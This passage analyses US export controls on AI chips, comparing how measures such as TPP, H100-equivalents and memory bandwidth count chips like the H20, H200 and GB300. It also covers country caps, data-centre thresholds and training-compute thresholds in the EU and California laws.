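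Nvidia later made $2.4 billion in licensed sales of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to Chinese customers in the quarter ending 25 October. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it had stopped shipping them. Financial Express reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, where the government wants companies to use domestic chips. For now, Beijing's import policy limits Chinese serving capacity more than either American threshold does.

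### Caps for countries and data centres

Unlike a rule about single chips, a cap on a country's total requires a way to add chips together. The best-known example of such a cap is in the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the cap for most countries outside a group of close allies as 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the number of chips instead, and states that a government could double its cap by aligning its policies with America's.

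The conversion divides 790 million TPP by the H100's 15,832 to get about 49,900 chips. The same TPP in other chips would have given a country a very different serving capacity.

| 790 million TPP spent on | Chips | H100e | Bandwidth-equivalents | Agents on DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 49,900 | 49,900 | 49,900 | – |
| H200s | 49,900 | 49,900 | 71,500 | 70,000 |
| GB300s | 13,200 | 32,900 | 31,400 | 757,000 |

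The last column uses AA-AgentPerf benchmark results at 30 tokens per second per agent. A country that used its whole allowance to buy GB300s could have served almost eleven times as many agents as one that bought H200s, even though the GB300 is rated higher under TPP than under the H100e. The difference would be about twofold by the Inference Performance Index.

H20s wouldn't have counted toward the cap. The caps applied to chips in export category 3A090.a, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, and the H20 falls below that category's limits. Even if H20s had counted, at 2,368 TPP each, 334,000 of them would have fit within the cap, with eight times the total memory bandwidth of the H100s it allowed. Under the actual rule, a country could have bought its full allowance of H100s and then any number of H20s. This gap was more theoretical than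 practical, because Nvidia made the H20 for China, which had no allowance under the rule.

Even for chips in the category, the caps didn't cover all of a country's stock. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explained that chips shipped under an ordinary licence would count against the national total, while companies with approved data centres would get separate allowances.

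The country caps never took effect. BIS announced in May 2025, just before companies would have had to comply, that it wouldn't enforce the rule. It formally repealed most of the rule, including the caps, only on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists what survived, mainly the worldwide reach of controls on chips that companies make abroad with American technology, and an exception for chip manufacturing.

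The rule that repealed them introduced a threshold in summed TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that gives companies from China or other embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing the chips among linked sites. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low, since the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence under its exception for small orders.

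The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, or exactly 200 GB300s. BIS wants to prevent the use of such computing power for "training or running" advanced models, so inference is part of the stated purpose. But the threshold treats 758 H200s and 200 GB300s as equal, even though on DeepSeek-V4-Pro the H200s could serve about 1,100 agents and the GB300s about 11,500. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers the same 3A090 family of chips and the servers that contain them, so the H20 again doesn't count toward the threshold if its category hasn't changed.

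The choice of unit also affects an older requirement, which BIS reinterpreted in the new rule. An exporter already needs a licence to supply a data centre if a Chinese company is its "primary" remote user, which BIS defines as using more than 50% of the data centre's total compute. If a Chinese company rents all the GB300s in a data centre with 1,000 GB300s and 2,500 H200s, it uses 60% of the TPP, 50% of the H100e and 40% of the memory bandwidth. BIS would presumably use TPP, but a percentage of "compute" is ambiguous until the rule specifies a unit.

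### Holding China to a tenth of America's compute

Unlike the Diffusion Rule, Representative Moolenaar's proposal would raise China's limit as the American stock grows, and would count memory and network bandwidth as well as arithmetic. H20s would then matter a great deal, since China's total includes about 1.5 million of them.

If the United States had 70% of the world's 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, it had about 14 million. Dividing the Chinese estimates by the American ones gives three rough answers, depending on the details.

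| Unit | One H20 | China's stock as a share of America's |
|---|---|---|
| H100e | 0.15 | 13% |
| Bandwidth-equivalents | 1.19 | 25% |
| Inference Performance Index, approximate | – | 7% |

The last row assumes that China had no Blackwell chips, that its other chips scored as well per H100e as America's older ones, and that Blackwell made up 40% of America's arithmetic. China would have been somewhat over the cap in operations, far over it in bandwidth, and under it in capacity to serve agents. Using the lowest estimate of smuggling, it would have been at about 10% in operations. Officials could therefore have justified either stopping all sales or allowing many more, depending on the unit they chose.

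Measuring in TPP would give a similar result to measuring in H100e, with a slightly lower Chinese share because TPP rates the GB300 higher. A formula that averaged TPP and bandwidth would need weights, and these would determine how many chips American companies could sell. Separate caps on TPP and bandwidth would avoid a dispute over the weights. China would have to stay below both caps, so its H20s would count fully against the bandwidth cap.

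The proposal has a more basic problem, whatever unit it uses. China's total includes Huawei's chips and smuggled ones, which American officials cannot count precisely or license. They could only make room for those chips by reducing legal sales.

### Counting the operations that trained a model

Laws about AI models count the total operations used in training, so they don't need to compare chips. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. Its developer then has extra duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold for covered models at $10^{26}$ operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, which is above the European threshold but below the Californian one.

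These are amounts of work, whereas TPP and the H100e are rates. An operation counts once, whether an H20 or a GB300 performs it, and an idle arithmetic unit adds nothing. Connecting the two kinds of measure takes a utilisation and a length of time:

$$\text{operations} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{seconds}$$

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for model developers accept an estimate of this form. They also accept one based on the number of weights and training tokens, which needs no information about hardware.

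We can use this formula to compare the American data-centre threshold with the two laws. If 758 H100s each achieve 400 trillion operations per second, as Meta's did in training, they need about a year to perform $10^{25}$ operations and more than ten years for $10^{26}$. A Chinese company that stayed below 12 million TPP could therefore train a model that reached the European threshold, but only slowly. It could serve such a model to users much sooner than it could train one, and the number of operations used in training does not indicate how much hardware serving requires.

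### Text generation inside reinforcement learning

Training used to consist almost entirely of large parallel calculations, for which a chip like the H20 is poorly suited. Reinforcement learning has changed this. In this stage of training, the model attempts a task many times, software or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model writes its attempts one token at a time, so much of this stage is ordinary decode.

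Excluding attention, generating a token takes about two operations per active weight, and training on it takes about six, because the chips process the text again and then work backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change. The next table combines these counts with speeds from earlier comparisons. It uses the share of peak speed the chips reached on DeepSeek's models for generation, and an assumed 40% of the 16-bit peak for training.

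| | Operations per active weight | H100 speed, trillion operations/s | H20 speed, trillion operations/s | H20 relative to the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating a token | 2 | 300 | 104 | 0.35 |
| Learning from a token | 6 | 400 | 60 | 0.15 |

Developers often discard some attempts, such as those on tasks the model always solves. If they train on one generated token in four, generation makes up 57% of the operations and 64% of the time on H100s. A developer with both kinds of chip can use the H100s for training and the H20s for generation. For every 1,000 H100s that update the weights, about 5,100 H20s could generate the text, which would otherwise take another 1,800 H100s. The whole fleet counts as about 1,770 H100e but does the work of 2,800 H100s.

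Slow connections between the two groups of chips matter less than in other training, because the H20s send back text and scores, which are small, and receive new weights only occasionally. At 50 gigabytes per second, Kimi K2.6's 500 gigabytes of weights take ten seconds to arrive. The generating chips could be in another building, as long as the training method can use attempts from a slightly older version of the model.

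The H100e therefore understates what China's H20s can add to training current models, although by much less than one might expect from the eightfold gap in bandwidth. As in serving, H20s would do better with grouped-query attention, and the developer would need far fewer of them.

Both laws include this stage. California's counts the computing power for the original training run together with that for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The AI Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, include work done before release to improve a model, such as generating synthetic data. Both laws can naturally be read to cover attempts that the developer generates and then discards, although neither text states this explicitly.

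Generating text, however, adds relatively few operations. For a model with 32 billion active weights, like Kimi K2.6, a trillion generated tokens take $6.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations, less than 1% of the European threshold. At the speed in the table, generating them would take about 59,000 chip-hours on H100s. With smaller batches, the same number of operations would take many more hours. A threshold set in operations accurately reflects the arithmetic in reinforcement learning, but it increasingly understates the hardware time behind a model as developers move effort into this stage.

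A count of training operations also leaves out the compute used after release. A company can improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer, which takes more inference but no further training. This is a modest flaw when deciding which developers should assess their models' risks, because a developer can estimate training operations before the model exists. A regulator who wanted to know how widely a model could operate would need to ask about chips.

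### Adding measures to a rule

BIS has tried several combinations of measures, and Nvidia adapted to the first two by making the H800 and the H20. If BIS had relied only on the two numbers in the January 2026 rule, Nvidia's obvious next product would have been something like half a GB200 with extra memory and fast links.

Another numerical limit, such as one on memory capacity, would exclude some of these designs, but companies could design new chips to meet it. The condition that a chip must already be on sale in America is probably more effective, because a company can't design a new chip to meet it. However, BIS must revise the rule whenever it wants to admit a newer product. The tariff's narrow bands work in much the same way, since they describe particular chips more than they measure performance.

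Simple specifications are easier to verify than results. A laboratory can confirm peak arithmetic speed, memory capacity and bandwidth from a sample of chips. Bandwidth takes care to verify because chips don't reach the listed figure. Liu measured 81% of listed bandwidth on H20s. At that rate, a chip listed at 8,000 gigabytes per second would measure 6,480, just under BIS's limit of 6,500. TPP is explicitly a theoretical peak, but the rule's definition of DRAM bandwidth doesn't specify whether the listed or the measured figure counts.

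Measured serving capacity would be much harder to use in law. Software updates can multiply a chip's throughput within months, as they did for AMD's MI355X, so a chip could be legal when exported and exceed the limit a few months later. Exporters would also have an incentive to submit poorly tuned software. The Inference Performance Index avoids both problems because it is calculated, not measured, but BIS would have to specify a reference model, context length and arrangement of chips in the regulations, and each would soon be out of date.

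The value of a second measure depends on what officials want to prevent. To keep powerful single chips out of a country, they can set separate ceilings for arithmetic and bandwidth without deciding how to weigh one against the other. The main drawback is that the ceilings may block a chip with one strong specification and little overall value. If officials want to limit a customer's total computing capacity, a second ceiling helps only with some chips. If BIS had added a limit of 2,500 terabytes per second to the data-centre threshold, about the bandwidth of 750 H100s, and extended it to H20s, a Chinese customer could have rented about 630 H20s instead of an unlimited number. The customer could still have rented 200 GB300s, because their combined bandwidth is only 1,600 terabytes per second.
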